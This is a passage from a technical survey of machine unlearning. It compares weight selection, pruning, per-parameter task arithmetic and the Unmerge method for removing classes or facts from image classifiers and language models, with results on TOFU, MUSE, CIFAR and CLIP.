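Other unlearning methods also change only selected weights, and researchers have compared some of those selections with random ones. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested SalUn, which updates the weights most sensitive to the forget set. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and made each forget one class by training on random labels. One version could change only the half of the weights that SalUn selected, another only a random half, and a third all of them. All three used the same loss, learning rate and amount of training.

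All three versions stopped predicting the forgotten class on CIFAR-10. To find out what remained inside the network, Habbati and colleagues averaged its internal features for five pictures of the forgotten class and checked whether other pictures of that class lay closest to this average. They did in 93.2% of cases with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% for the retrained model. An equivalence test confirmed that the three versions differed by less than five percentage points. On CIFAR-100 the same measurement was too noisy to show whether the versions differed, but there was again no meaningful difference when a linear classifier was trained on the internal features.

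Two further measurements help explain the result. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient on the forget set was in the last part of the network before masking, so every version changed much the same region. SalUn's masks were also barely specific to the class being forgotten. Its masks for two different classes overlapped by 0.397, where identical masks score 1 and random ones 0.333. A mask computed from the *retain* set overlapped with the forget-class mask almost as much, at 0.395.

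Language models give a similar result. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B on the 10% TOFU task. They focused on the MLP blocks, where much of a transformer's factual knowledge seems to reside. Each block adds up thousands of stored "value vectors" in proportions that depend on the input. Three published methods ranked these vectors by relevance to the forget set, and negative preference optimisation then changed only the top 10%. Changing a random 10% instead gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods. On Llama it scored 0.529, against 0.525 for the best method, and on OLMo it scored 0.582, against 0.542.

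The ranking methods might simply have picked the wrong vectors, so the researchers built a case in which they knew the right ones:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set alone, which gave them the retrained model.
2. They taught it the forget set while allowing only a random 10% of the value vectors to change.
3. They ran unlearning twice, once on those same vectors and once on a different random 10%.

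Knowing the true location gave no significant advantage. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two scores, every p-value was above 0.3. Changing the wrong vectors could bring the outputs of the MLP blocks about as close to those of the retrained model as changing the right ones.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, found more value in locating the right weights. They continued pre-training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on data that included personal details of invented people. They split these people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups then became the forget set. They measured how well an unlearning method finds the right weights by the probability that a weight from the forget groups' share scores higher for change than a weight from outside it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

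The best existing method scored 0.515 on email addresses with the 1B model, even though it suppressed the addresses well. A simple gradient method given the true locations scored 0.915, suppressed the addresses about as well and kept more of the model's general ability. It also leaked the fewest addresses after further fine-tuning on other people's data, although for numerical fields such as phone numbers it was no more resistant than the best existing method. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the robustness of unlearning depends heavily on how the components to edit are chosen.

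The two language-model experiments do not directly conflict. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured the model immediately after unlearning, while the advantage in LACUNA was clearest after an attempt to restore the knowledge. LACUNA's comparison is also less controlled, because the method given the true locations used a different loss from the strongest competing method.

Both experiments, and the one on SalUn, choose the weights first and then train, so the optimiser can find a solution among whatever weights it may change. Masking a task vector instead deletes parts of a finished edit, and no later training compensates for a bad choice of weights. Location could therefore matter more for subtraction than these results suggest. One could test this directly on LACUNA's models by comparing a forget vector with the known locations and masking it accordingly, but Boglioni and colleagues did not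 include subtraction among their methods.

### Pruning the forget vector

Cai and colleagues masked a finished vector in a language model. As an alternative to their per-weight multipliers, they set the smallest elements of the TOFU forget vector to zero and left the rest unchanged, hoping to reduce damage to the retain set. They also tried halving every element. The table gives the results for the 1B Llama. Forget quality is best at 0, and the retrained model's retain-set extraction is about 0.75.

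| Share of TOFU to forget | Forget quality: plain | Pruned | Halved | Retain-set extraction: plain | Pruned | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.39 | −0.39 | −1.45 | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.611 |
| 5% | −5.62 | −5.32 | −1.25 | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.396 |
| 10% | −12.51 | −8.76 | −2.76 | 0.114 | 0.136 | 0.309 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that pruning does poorly on the harder tasks. This is because pruning barely changed the vector's effects. The pruned vector still removed the target, with forget-set extraction almost the same as before pruning, and it still erased most of what the model should have kept. The over-forgetting must therefore come mainly from the larger elements, which pruning by size leaves alone. Halving the vector, which weakens those elements too, protected the retain set far better.

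How much the paper pruned is unclear. It reports a setting of 0.5 and defines it as a percentage, which would mean removing one element in 200. A fraction of one half seems more likely, because removing so few of the smallest elements could hardly have changed forget quality by almost four points on the 10% task. If the setting does mean half a percent, the table provides no evidence about sparsity.

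Pruning by size also differs from sign consensus, which can keep a small element if its sign is the same in every copy and remove a large one if its sign varies. The failure of one rule on TOFU is therefore only weak evidence about the other.

### Most fine-tuning changes are redundant

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that language models perform almost as well without most of the individual weight changes that fine-tuning makes. Their method, DARE, deletes a random share $p$ of a task vector's elements and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, an element of 0.001 has a 10% chance of becoming 0.01 and a 90% chance of becoming zero, so its average is still 0.001. Models fine-tuned for instructions, mathematics or code kept nearly all their performance after losing 90% of their changes, and the largest, with 70 billion weights, could lose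 99%.

Without DARE's rescaling, deleting just 30–40% of the changes from fine-tuning noticeably hurt performance. DARE also works only on these changes. Deleting even 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves reduced performance almost to zero.

DARE works because a layer adds up many contributions, and the random errors largely cancel. If $m$ changes contribute equally to an output, the typical relative error after deletion is

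$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,m}}$$

For $m = 4{,}096$ this is about 5% at $p = 0.9$ and 16% at $p = 0.99$. Doubling $m$ reduces the second figure to 11%, which may partly explain why larger models, whose layers are wider, tolerate more deletion. Real contributions vary in size and partly cancel, so actual errors would be larger. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) makes a related argument, based on the law of large numbers, that the loss after deletion and rescaling stays close to that of the fine-tuned model, whatever the dataset.

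That last condition matters for unlearning. Since the thinned vector $\hat\tau$ equals $\tau$ on average, its expected first-order effect on the retain set is also the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\lambda\,\hat\tau\cdot\nabla L_{\text{r}}\right] = -\lambda\,\tau\cdot\nabla L_{\text{r}}$$

Random deletion could therefore produce a forget vector that changes only 10% of a language model's weights but does as much damage as the full vector. A small edit is safer only if the rule for choosing its weights separates the knowledge to be forgotten from what the model should keep. DARE also makes it harder to conclude from a successful sparse edit that the changed weights store the knowledge, because changing a random set of weights may work too.

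Forget vectors may not be equally redundant. Yu and colleagues believe ordinary fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities the model already has, whereas TOFU teaches facts about fictional people. The weight changes they studied were usually below 0.002. After continued pre-training, in which a model learns from much more text, changes reached about 0.03 and DARE stopped working. A vector for a long novel or a news archive might be closer to that case.

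Cai and colleagues also multiplied each element of the forget vector by a random number between 0 and 1. If every element had its own number, this should have behaved much like halving the whole vector, by the same averaging that makes DARE work. On the 10% task, however, forget-set extraction was 0.228 with a standard deviation of 0.256, compared with a stable 0.082 after halving. Either the forget vector is much less redundant than Yu and colleagues' vectors, or many elements shared the same random number in each run. The second explanation seems more likely, since a shared multiplier close to zero would leave the model almost unedited.

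### Weights that training leaves unchanged

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it what to write, produces a different kind of sparsity. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of the weights across seven algorithms and ten models, with the changes spread over nearly all the weight matrices. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar figures for reinforcement learning and finds that supervised fine-tuning changed about 85–95% of the weights.

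Forget vectors normally come from supervised fine-tuning, so they should start out dense and need a mask to become sparse. Reinforcement learning might matter when the unwanted behaviour came from it. The sets of weights it changed overlapped more than expected by chance, both across random seeds and across different training data. As with SalUn's masks, overlap between different kinds of data suggests that many of these weights are ones that training tends to change regardless of the data.

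Rounding can also leave weights unchanged. Developers often train and store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between 1/64 and 1/32 (about 0.016 and 0.031), this format has only 128 values, spaced $2^{-13}$ (about 0.00012) apart. A weight near 0.02 can therefore change only in multiples of about 0.00012, and rounding erases any change smaller than half that step.

Cai and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 on TOFU, and common optimisers take steps of roughly that size. If a training program stored a weight of 0.02 only in bfloat16, each step would round back to the starting value. Only weights below about 0.004, where the format's values are closer together, would change. Many programs avoid this by keeping a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights during training, so that small steps add up. But a total change of less than 0.00006 to the 0.02 weight is still lost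 when the program saves it in bfloat16.

Rounding would affect small forget sets most. The 1% TOFU task has 40 question-answer pairs, so with batches of 32, Cai and colleagues' 20 epochs amount to about 40 updates. No weight could move much more than 0.0004, which is about three bfloat16 steps for a weight of 0.02, and many changes would round to zero. If the smallest elements of the task vector were already zero, that could explain why pruning made no difference on this task, but we would need to know the precision of the saved weights to check.

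Rounding could make the result of sign consensus misleadingly sparse. Zero is neither positive nor negative, so the signs are no longer unanimous if a small change rounds to zero in even one copy. The merged vector for a language model stored in bfloat16 might be more than 90% zeros, even if the surviving weights are no more closely linked to the forget set. Rounding can also weaken the edit itself, because subtracting an element of 0.00005 from a bfloat16 weight of 0.02 has no effect. Researchers can avoid both problems by computing and storing the vectors and the edited model in 32 bits.

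### What a pool of fine-tunes would cost

Kim and colleagues measured sparsity only in CLIP. Of the language-model studies above, Mukherjee and colleagues' comes closest to a comparable measurement, but it reports overlap in which weights change, not in the direction they change. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of reweighting a forget vector, but not sign consensus. These studies therefore provide no language-model figure to compare with CLIP's 90.3%.

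Obtaining one would take a modest amount of computing time. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B Llama on the forget set of the 10% TOFU task in 4.83 minutes on one A100, a data-centre chip. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a 7B model would take about 34 minutes, and a pool of 30 copies about 17 hours. Training usually needs about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so ten epochs on the 0.8 million tokens to forget in the MUSE news task come to $6 \times 7\times10^9 \times 0.8\times10^6 \times 10 \approx 3.4\times10^{17}$ operations. At 40% of an A100's peak speed, that takes about 45 minutes per copy, or 22 hours for all 30. Updating every weight of a 7B model normally needs more memory than one A100 has, so the work would have to be split across several chips.

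For routine unlearning, the pool would cancel one of the method's main advantages. On the 1B model, 30 fine-tunes for the 10% task would take about 145 minutes, while the best training-based method in Cai and colleagues' comparison took 23 minutes. A fair comparison would also count that method's failed tuning attempts. A smaller pool might be enough. On CLIP, ten fine-tunes achieved nearly as much forgetting on Cars and DTD as 30 did, and ten would take about 48 minutes on the 1B model.

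## Interference: why forgetting one thing damages another

Plain subtraction removed the model's knowledge of the chosen TOFU authors, but also most of what it had learned about the others. This damage is called interference, and it happens because the knowledge meant to be kept shares weights or internal directions with what the edit removes.

Two sets of data interfere when learning either one would push the same weight in the same direction, so that subtracting the task vector undoes a change the retained knowledge needs. Cai and colleagues looked for this on the 1% TOFU task by comparing each of the 30 largest elements of the negated task vector with the gradient of the retain-set error. For most of these elements, subtraction moved the weight in the direction that increases that error.

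Interference in the activations depends on how an edit changes a layer's output. A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix, so subtracting $\lambda\tau$ from that matrix changes the output by $-\lambda\tau x$. If $\tau x = 0$ for every retain input, the edit doesn't change the layer's output on those inputs, however many weights it changes. If this holds in every edited layer, the model's outputs on the retain set stay the same, as weight disentanglement requires. With several task vectors, disentanglement means that each one affects only its own task, whichever others are also applied.

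### A layer with two weights

The smallest useful example is a linear layer with two weights and one output. Let the forget input be $(1, 0)$ and the retain input $(0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Each gradient step changes the weights by a multiple of the input, so fine-tuning on the forget input can only produce a task vector along $(1, 0)$.

| Change to the weights | Forget output, (1, 0) | Retain output, (0.8, 0.6) | Another input, (0, 1) | Length of the edit |
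|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1.33) | −1 | 0 | +1.33 | 1.67 |

Subtracting along the forget input changes the retain output 80% as much as the forget output. Changing $\lambda$ scales both changes equally, so it cannot improve this ratio. In a full model a smaller $\lambda$ can still help, because the model can still give a memorised answer after a modest change in the scores, as long as the right token still scores highest. This is probably why halving the vector protected the TOFU retain set better than pruning did.

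The edit in the last row is orthogonal to the retain input, so it does not change the output for that input. However, it must be 1.67 times as long as the original edit to achieve the same forgetting, and it changes the output for a third input that the original edit did not affect. In general, if the cosine between the forget and retain inputs is $c$, the orthogonal edit must be $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as long as the original. This factor is 1.15 for a cosine of 0.5 and 7.1 for 0.99. If the two inputs point in the same direction, no edit can achieve the forgetting without also changing the output for the retain input.

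### Weighting each element separately

Cai and colleagues address interference in the weights. Their per-parameter task arithmetic gives each element of the task vector its own multiplier $w_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_{\text{new},i} = \theta_{\text{full},i} - w_i\,\tau_i$$

The multiplier depends on two gradients for that weight, $g_{\text{f}}$ on the forget set and $g_{\text{r}}$ on the retain set, both measured once on the base model. There are two formulas:

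$$w^{\text{grad}} = \frac{|g_{\text{f}}| + \epsilon}{|g_{\text{f}}| + |g_{\text{r}}| + 2\epsilon} \qquad\qquad w^{\text{Fisher}} = \frac{g_{\text{f}}^2 + \epsilon}{g_{\text{f}}^2 + g_{\text{r}}^2 + 2\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The name of the second formula comes from Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. Squaring pushes the multipliers closer to 0 or 1. In the three-weight model from earlier, suppose the forget gradient is three times the retain gradient for the first weight, and the reverse for the third:

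| | Weight 1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Task vector | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Multiplier, gradient formula | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Multiplier, Fisher formula | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After plain subtraction | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| After subtraction, gradient formula | 0.475 | 0.975 |
| After subtraction, Fisher formula | 0.43 | 0.96 |

The formulas are crude in two ways. They ignore signs, so they also shrink an element whose subtraction would have helped the retain set. And the Fisher formula squares the average gradient, whereas Fisher information averages the squared gradients of individual examples. If the gradients for two retained facts are equal and opposite at some weight, they average to zero, and the weight looks unimportant although both facts depend on it.

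The method still improved on plain subtraction, which left retain-set extraction at 0.207 in the 1B Llama and 0.304 in the 3B. The table shows averages over the 1%, 5% and 10% TOFU tasks.

| | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, gradient formula | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.556 | −0.69 |
| 1B, Fisher formula | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.562 | −0.87 |
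| 1B, retrained model | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 | 0 |
| 3B, gradient formula | 0.082 | 0.563 | 0.664 | −0.67 |
| 3B, Fisher formula | 0.092 | 0.613 | 0.665 | −1.21 |
| 3B, retrained model | 0.066 | 0.887 | 0.657 | 0 |

Forget quality came close to that of the retrained model, but retention did not. With the better formula, retain-set extraction reached 55% of the retrained model's level at 1B and 69% at 3B. On the 10% task, it reached only 40% and 53%. Model utility doesn't reflect this loss at 3B, where the edited model scores slightly above the retrained one.

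Much of the improvement also comes from shrinking the vector, which can be done by multiplying it by a single constant. The next table compares the Fisher formula with halving every element and with a variant that raises the gradients to the fourth power instead of squaring them, all on the 1B model.

| Share of TOFU to forget | Retain-set extraction: halved | Fisher | Fourth power | Forget-set extraction: halved | Fisher | Fourth power |
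|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.611 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.094 |
| 5% | 0.396 | 0.348 | 0.420 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| 10% | 0.309 | 0.295 | 0.354 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.088 |

Halving keeps more of the retain set than the Fisher formula on all three tasks, though it forgets slightly less and has worse forget quality. The fourth-power variant is better than halving on both measures when the request covers 1% of the data. At 5%, it keeps a little more for about the same forgetting. At 10%, it keeps more but forgets less, and its forget quality is worse (−3.49 against −2.76). Individual multipliers therefore have a modest advantage over a well-chosen constant, and that advantage shrinks as the forget set grows.

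Another variant, which Cai and colleagues count as a successful design, supports this reading. It computes the multiplier as $e^{|g_{\text{f}}|}/(e^{|g_{\text{f}}|}+e^{|g_{\text{r}}|})$. The gradient for any one weight of a language model is usually very small, so both exponentials are close to 1 and nearly every multiplier is close to one half. The variant's retain-set extraction was 0.606, 0.390 and 0.310 on the three tasks, almost exactly the same as with halving.

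The difference from plain subtraction was largest on the MUSE news task. The base-model recipe with $\lambda = 1$ made the model output gibberish, and knowledge recall on the retain set fell from 55.5 to 2.3. The Fisher formula kept that recall at 46.4 and brought verbatim recall of the forget set to 19.1, compared with 56.0 and 20.2 for the retrained model. Cai and colleagues give no result for a halved vector on MUSE, so it is unknown how much the individual multipliers contributed.

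Unlike plain subtraction, the method needs some retained data. A fifth of the data gave nearly the same results as all of it, and measuring the gradients on the full data added about two minutes for the 1B model.

### Finding directions that only the forget set uses

Unmerge, the method of Tang and colleagues, works on interference in the activations. It relies on the fact used in the two-weight example, that training changes a linear layer only along the inputs the layer receives. If forget and retain data reach a layer along partly different directions, an edit can favour the directions that belong to the forget set. The procedure for each layer is:

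1. Subtract the starting weights from the full model's weights. The result, $\tau_{\text{m}}$, is a merged task vector that contains what the model learned from both sets.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the inputs that reach the layer. Choose a small number of directions that represent the forget inputs, and do the same for the retain inputs. Store them as the columns of $Q_{\text{f}}$ and $Q_{\text{r}}$.
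3. Restrict the forget vector to the form $\tau_{\text{f}} = BQ_{\text{f}}^\top$, so that it responds only to the forget directions.
4. Choose $B$ by minimising a three-term objective.
5. Subtract $\lambda\tau_{\text{f}}$ from the full model's weights, but only in the later layers.

The forget directions can be principal directions, along which the forget inputs vary most, or probe directions, which emphasise what distinguishes a group of forget inputs from the retain inputs. Probe directions come from simple classifiers trained to tell the two apart.

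With $P_{\text{f}} = Q_{\text{f}}Q_{\text{f}}^\top$ and $P_{\text{r}} = Q_{\text{r}}Q_{\text{r}}^\top$, which project onto the forget and retain directions, the objective is

$$\min_{\tau_{\text{f}}}\; \|(\tau_{\text{m}}-\tau_{\text{f}})P_{\text{f}}\|^2 + \beta\,\|\tau_{\text{f}}P_{\text{r}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|\tau_{\text{f}}\|^2$$

The first term rewards removing everything the model learned along the forget directions. The $\beta$ term penalises any effect on the retain directions, and the $\gamma$ term keeps the edit small. (Tang and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ for the scaling coefficient.) The objective is quadratic, so it has an exact solution:

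$$B = \tau_{\text{m}}Q_{\text{f}}\left((1+\gamma)I + \beta\,CC^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad C = Q_{\text{f}}^\top Q_{\text{r}}$$

The matrix $C$ measures the overlap between the two sets of directions. After a suitable rotation, each forget direction has an overlap $\sigma$ with the retain directions, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and the solution multiplies what the model learned along it by

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma+\beta\sigma^2}$$

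With $\beta = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, one setting from the image experiments, a private direction, which only the forget set uses, gets a multiplier of 0.67, and a direction with an overlap of 0.8 gets 0.21. The scaling coefficient of 2.5 in those experiments raises these to 1.67 and 0.53, so the edit removes more than the whole learned component along the private direction and about half along the shared one. This weighting would not help in the two-weight example, because the only forget direction there is the shared one, and shrinking it leaves the ratio at 80%. The method needs several forget directions with different overlaps.

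### Unmerge on image classifiers

Tang and colleagues tested class removal on ResNet-50, a larger version of the ResNet-18 that Kim and colleagues used. They removed groups of five related classes, such as trees, from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They also removed ten classes of dogs and cats from Tiny ImageNet. Their overall score is the product of three factors, one each for the forget, retain and test images. Each factor is 1 minus the gap in accuracy between the edited and retrained models on those images. The table gives results for models that started from pre-trained weights, with the CIFAR-100 figures averaged over three groups.

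| | CIFAR-100: forget | Retain | Test | Score | Tiny ImageNet: forget | Retain | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 74.5 | 1 |
| Plain subtraction | 2.3 | 95.1 | 72.8 | 0.858 | 0.3 | 89.7 | 62.6 | 0.789 |
| NegMerge | 3.4 | 95.8 | 73.5 | 0.860 | 0.9 | 91.6 | 64.3 | 0.816 |
| Projection | 0.3 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 0.962 | 1.9 | 93.3 | 63.9 | 0.819 |
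| Unmerge, best version | 0.1 | 99.8 | 79.3 | 0.985 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 73.6 | 0.990 |

Plain subtraction and NegMerge made the model forget the target classes but damaged its performance on the others, and NegMerge's sign consensus made little difference to that damage. On Tiny ImageNet, both methods reduced test accuracy by about 10 points or more, while Unmerge reduced it by less than one.

The comparison favours Unmerge somewhat. Unmerge uses retain images to find its directions, while plain subtraction and NegMerge use only the forget set. NegMerge also merged only three fine-tuned copies, far fewer than the 10 to 30 that Kim and colleagues used. And the table shows only the best of Unmerge's three versions for each dataset, which is principal directions on CIFAR-100 and one probe per class on Tiny ImageNet. The earlier projection method of Kodge, Saha and Roy also uses activations from the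 forget and retain sets, and it closes most of the gap with Unmerge on CIFAR-100. Information about the retain activations therefore seems to matter more on CIFAR-100 than the details of Unmerge's objective.

An ablation on the tree classes supports interference as the cause of the damage. With only the first term of the objective, scores across six versions ranged from 0.46 to 0.95, even after Tang and colleagues re-tuned the scaling coefficient. Adding only the retain penalty brought every version within 0.02 of the full objective's score.

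The reported image results, however, come from taking 100 optimiser steps towards the exact solution and stopping before reaching it. Stopping early makes little difference for probe directions but changes the edit substantially for principal directions. When Tang and colleagues tuned the exact solution separately, it came within 0.01 of the reported scores or beat them in five of six cases. In the sixth, principal directions on a network trained from scratch, it scored only 0.65.

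Overlap between forget and retain directions fell with depth. It was 0.8 to 1.0 in the first two of ResNet-50's four blocks and 0.4 to 0.6 in the last. An edit that avoids the retain inputs must be 2.3 times as long at an overlap of 0.9 and 1.15 times as long at 0.5, by the formula from the two-weight example. This explains why Unmerge edits late layers. Leaving the first 35 to 40 of the network's 53 convolutional layers unchanged preserved the forgetting and raised retain and test accuracy by 2 to 5 points. Early layers detect the edges and textures used to recognise every class, so forgetting a colour or a texture would probably require editing those layers instead.

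Tang and colleagues also compared weights directly, which tests this report's opening equation for perfect subtraction. Two models retrained from the same pre-trained weights differed from each other by 72–73% in relative terms. The unedited model and the models edited with Unmerge all differed from a retrained one by 75%. An edit can therefore succeed without bringing the weights closer to any particular retrained model, and distance in weight space is weak evidence of whether the edit removed the right component.

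### Forget sets without a direction of their own

The method fails when the forget set has no direction in weight space distinct from the retain set's. Tang and colleagues used it to forget 2,500 CIFAR-100 images drawn at random from all 100 classes. In 60 configurations, accuracy on the forget and retain images moved together at every strength. Lowering forget-set accuracy to the retrained model's level, about 85%, also lowered retain-set accuracy by 13 points.

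A subtler test used half of the training images of each tree class as the forget set and kept the other half. These are the accuracies for models that started from pre-trained weights:

| | Forget half | Retained half | Tree test images | Other test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.9 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained model | 74.2 | 100.0 | 74.8 | 85.5 |
| Unmerge, principal directions | 67.1 | 67.1 | 48.4 | 84.5 |
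| Unmerge, probe directions | 72.1 | 73.2 | 56.8 | 83.3 |

The edit did not separate the two halves, so it made the model worse at trees in general. The best versions still scored about 0.94 or higher overall because the retained trees were only 2.6% of the retain set. TOFU's model utility metric can hide damage in the same way.

Unmerge's separability score can flag some of these failures in advance. The score is the share of variation in the forget inputs that the chosen directions capture, multiplied by 1 minus those directions' average overlap with the retain directions. It was 0.17 for whole tree classes and 0.07 for random images, but it was also 0.17 for the half-classes. The score detects whether the forget images share a concept, but not whether the retain set contains the same concept.

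### The trial on Llama

Tang and colleagues came closest to testing one method on both image classifiers and language models, with a preliminary trial of the 3B Llama on the 10% TOFU task. They did not have to train any models, because the base, full and retrained models were already public.

The settings from the image experiments did not work. Principal directions for the forget and retain inputs overlapped by 0.87 to 0.91, and the edit lowered the probability of correct answers on both sets together, as it had with random images. Probe directions overlapped with the retain inputs by less than 0.13 but captured only 1–8% of the variation in the forget inputs, and retained knowledge deteriorated before forgetting was complete.

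The version that worked first removes the 1,024 strongest retain directions from the forget inputs, then takes the 64 main directions of what remains. It sets the retain penalty to zero, uses the exact solution, and edits the MLP blocks in the last 16 of the model's 28 layers. The scaling coefficient rises to 64, compared with at most 2.5 for images. This resembles the right-angled edit in the two-weight example, which avoids the retain input but has to be longer. Little of the merged vector lies along the remaining directions, so the edit goes far beyond subtracting what the model learned along them.

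The forget quality was a p-value of 0.13, so the test could not distinguish the edited model from the retrained one at the usual 5% level. The edited model gave correct answers about the forgotten authors a probability of 0.200, down from 0.951 before unlearning, compared with 0.124 for the retrained model.

Cai and colleagues used the same model and task, and both teams report the same score for the model before unlearning, so their results are comparable. Forget quality values are base-10 logarithms.

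| 10% TOFU task, 3B Llama | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | −10.2 | 0.551 |
| Per-parameter, gradient formula | −1.7 | 0.649 |
| Per-parameter, Fisher formula | −3.0 | 0.647 |
| Unmerge | −0.9 | 0.630 |
| Retrained model | 0 | 0.650 |

Unmerge comes closer to the retrained model on the forget set, and per-parameter arithmetic preserves slightly more utility. Tang and colleagues ran only one seed and tuned their settings on a measure that uses the retrained model, which would not exist in a real removal request. They also did not report retain-set extraction, the measure on which per-parameter arithmetic fell furthest short (0.432 and 0.474 on this task, against 0.899 for the retrained model). The trial shows that avoiding the retain directions can help in a language model too, but the choices that worked on images did not transfer.

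### Which tasks can subtraction separate?

In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), Hongkang Li and colleagues analyse a simplified case, a small transformer in which each task is to recognise one pattern and give a yes-or-no answer. They prove that subtracting a task's vector can remove that task while preserving another if the two are irrelevant to each other or contradictory.

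To first order, subtracting the task vector $\tau$ changes the retain-set error by $-\lambda\,\tau\cdot\nabla L_{\text{r}}$. If the forgotten and retained tasks are unrelated, the product is zero and the retained task is unaffected. If they conflict, learning one makes the model worse at the other, so removing one improves the other. For example, a model that unlearns cats mislabelled as trucks gets better at recognising cats. If the tasks are aligned, learning one helps with the other, so removing one harms the other.

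Neighbouring facts look aligned in the way language models store them, because their answers share a style. This fits the evidence from TOFU, where most of the largest elements in Cai and colleagues' sample pushed the retain set in the wrong direction, and the plain forget and retain directions in Llama almost coincided. The specific facts may still be nearly irrelevant to one another, because knowing one author's birthplace does not help with another's. Unmerge succeeded after removing the shared directions, which suggests that some of this specific knowledge can be separated.

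TOFU always removes whole authors, so it does not include the hardest case, which is forgetting some facts about a person while keeping others. For example, a real request might be to forget someone's address but keep their profession and published work. Those facts share a name as well as a format, so their inputs should overlap more than inputs about two different authors. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested such a request.

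### Repeated removal requests

Removal requests usually arrive over time, and the edits can interfere with each other. Under the theoretical condition, subtracting a forget task is safe for a retained task that contradicts it. But if two *forget* tasks contradict each other, subtracting the second can restore the first.

Lin and colleagues observed this interference when removing ImageNet classes from CLIP one at a time. Their method, CATA, fine-tunes the original CLIP rather than the edited model on each new class, so all the task vectors have the same starting point. It keeps only the largest elements of each vector (apparently 30% of them) and stores the result. To combine the stored vectors, it adds up the values for each weight, takes the sign of the sum, and averages only the values with that sign. For example, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 have a positive sum, so CATA averages 0.3 and 0.2 to get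 0.25, whereas averaging all three would give 0.13. CATA then subtracts 0.7 times the combined vector from the original model.

The table shows accuracy after five successive removals from the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP.

| | First class removed | Fourth class removed | Fifth class removed | Remaining classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64% | 22% | 90% | 59.4% |
| Ordinary averaging | 16% | 8% | 34% | 57.8% |
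| CATA | 0% | 0% | 2% | 54.3% |

With ordinary averaging, accuracy on the first class was 0% immediately after its removal but later rose to 16%. With CATA it stayed at 0%, though accuracy on the remaining classes fell by 3.4 points more than with ordinary averaging. On the larger ViT-L/14, CATA reduced accuracy on those classes by only 1.5 points, but accuracy on the fourth class rose from 0% to 8% after the fifth removal. Gradient ascent, applied to the same model in the same sequence, reduced accuracy on the remaining classes to about 6%.

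Lin and colleagues attribute CATA's advantage to the removal of conflicting elements. Part of the advantage may come from a stronger edit. If an element is 0.3 in one vector and zero in the other four, ordinary averaging reduces it to 0.06, while CATA keeps it at 0.3. Trimming creates many such elements, so CATA was subtracting much more unless ordinary averaging had a larger coefficient. A stronger edit would also explain the greater loss on the remaining classes. Their tests show that a larger coefficient reduces both the accuracy on removed classes and its later recovery. Comparing the two rules at equal damage to the remaining classes would separate the effect of removing conflicts from the effect of a stronger edit.

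The approach would be awkward for large language models because it stores a separate vector for every request. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, each vector takes 14 gigabytes before trimming.

Work on removing books from language models has focused on limiting the damage from each edit. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* proposes Stable Sequential Unlearning for books whose removal requests arrive one after another. The method fine-tunes the model on a book, then subtracts the resulting weight change. During fine-tuning, it adds a loss term with random labels to strengthen the forgetting and updates only the weights with large gradients on that book. Wuerkaixi and colleagues adjust the strength of each removal according to how closely it is related to earlier ones, but removing three Harry Potter novels in succession still considerably damaged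 the model's performance on the retained text.

A weight with a large gradient on the unwanted book may matter just as much for other novels, so changing it could damage what the model knows about them. Per-parameter arithmetic at least compares the weight's gradient on the unwanted book with its gradient on the retain set. It would need to repeat the comparison for each request, because the next book to be removed may come from the current retain set.

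## Model size and architecture

Interference depends partly on a model's capacity to represent different kinds of knowledge separately, so subtracting a task vector might do less damage in a larger model. The CLIP results seem to support this. There is less evidence from language models, and in both cases the models compared differ in more than size.

### Size in image models

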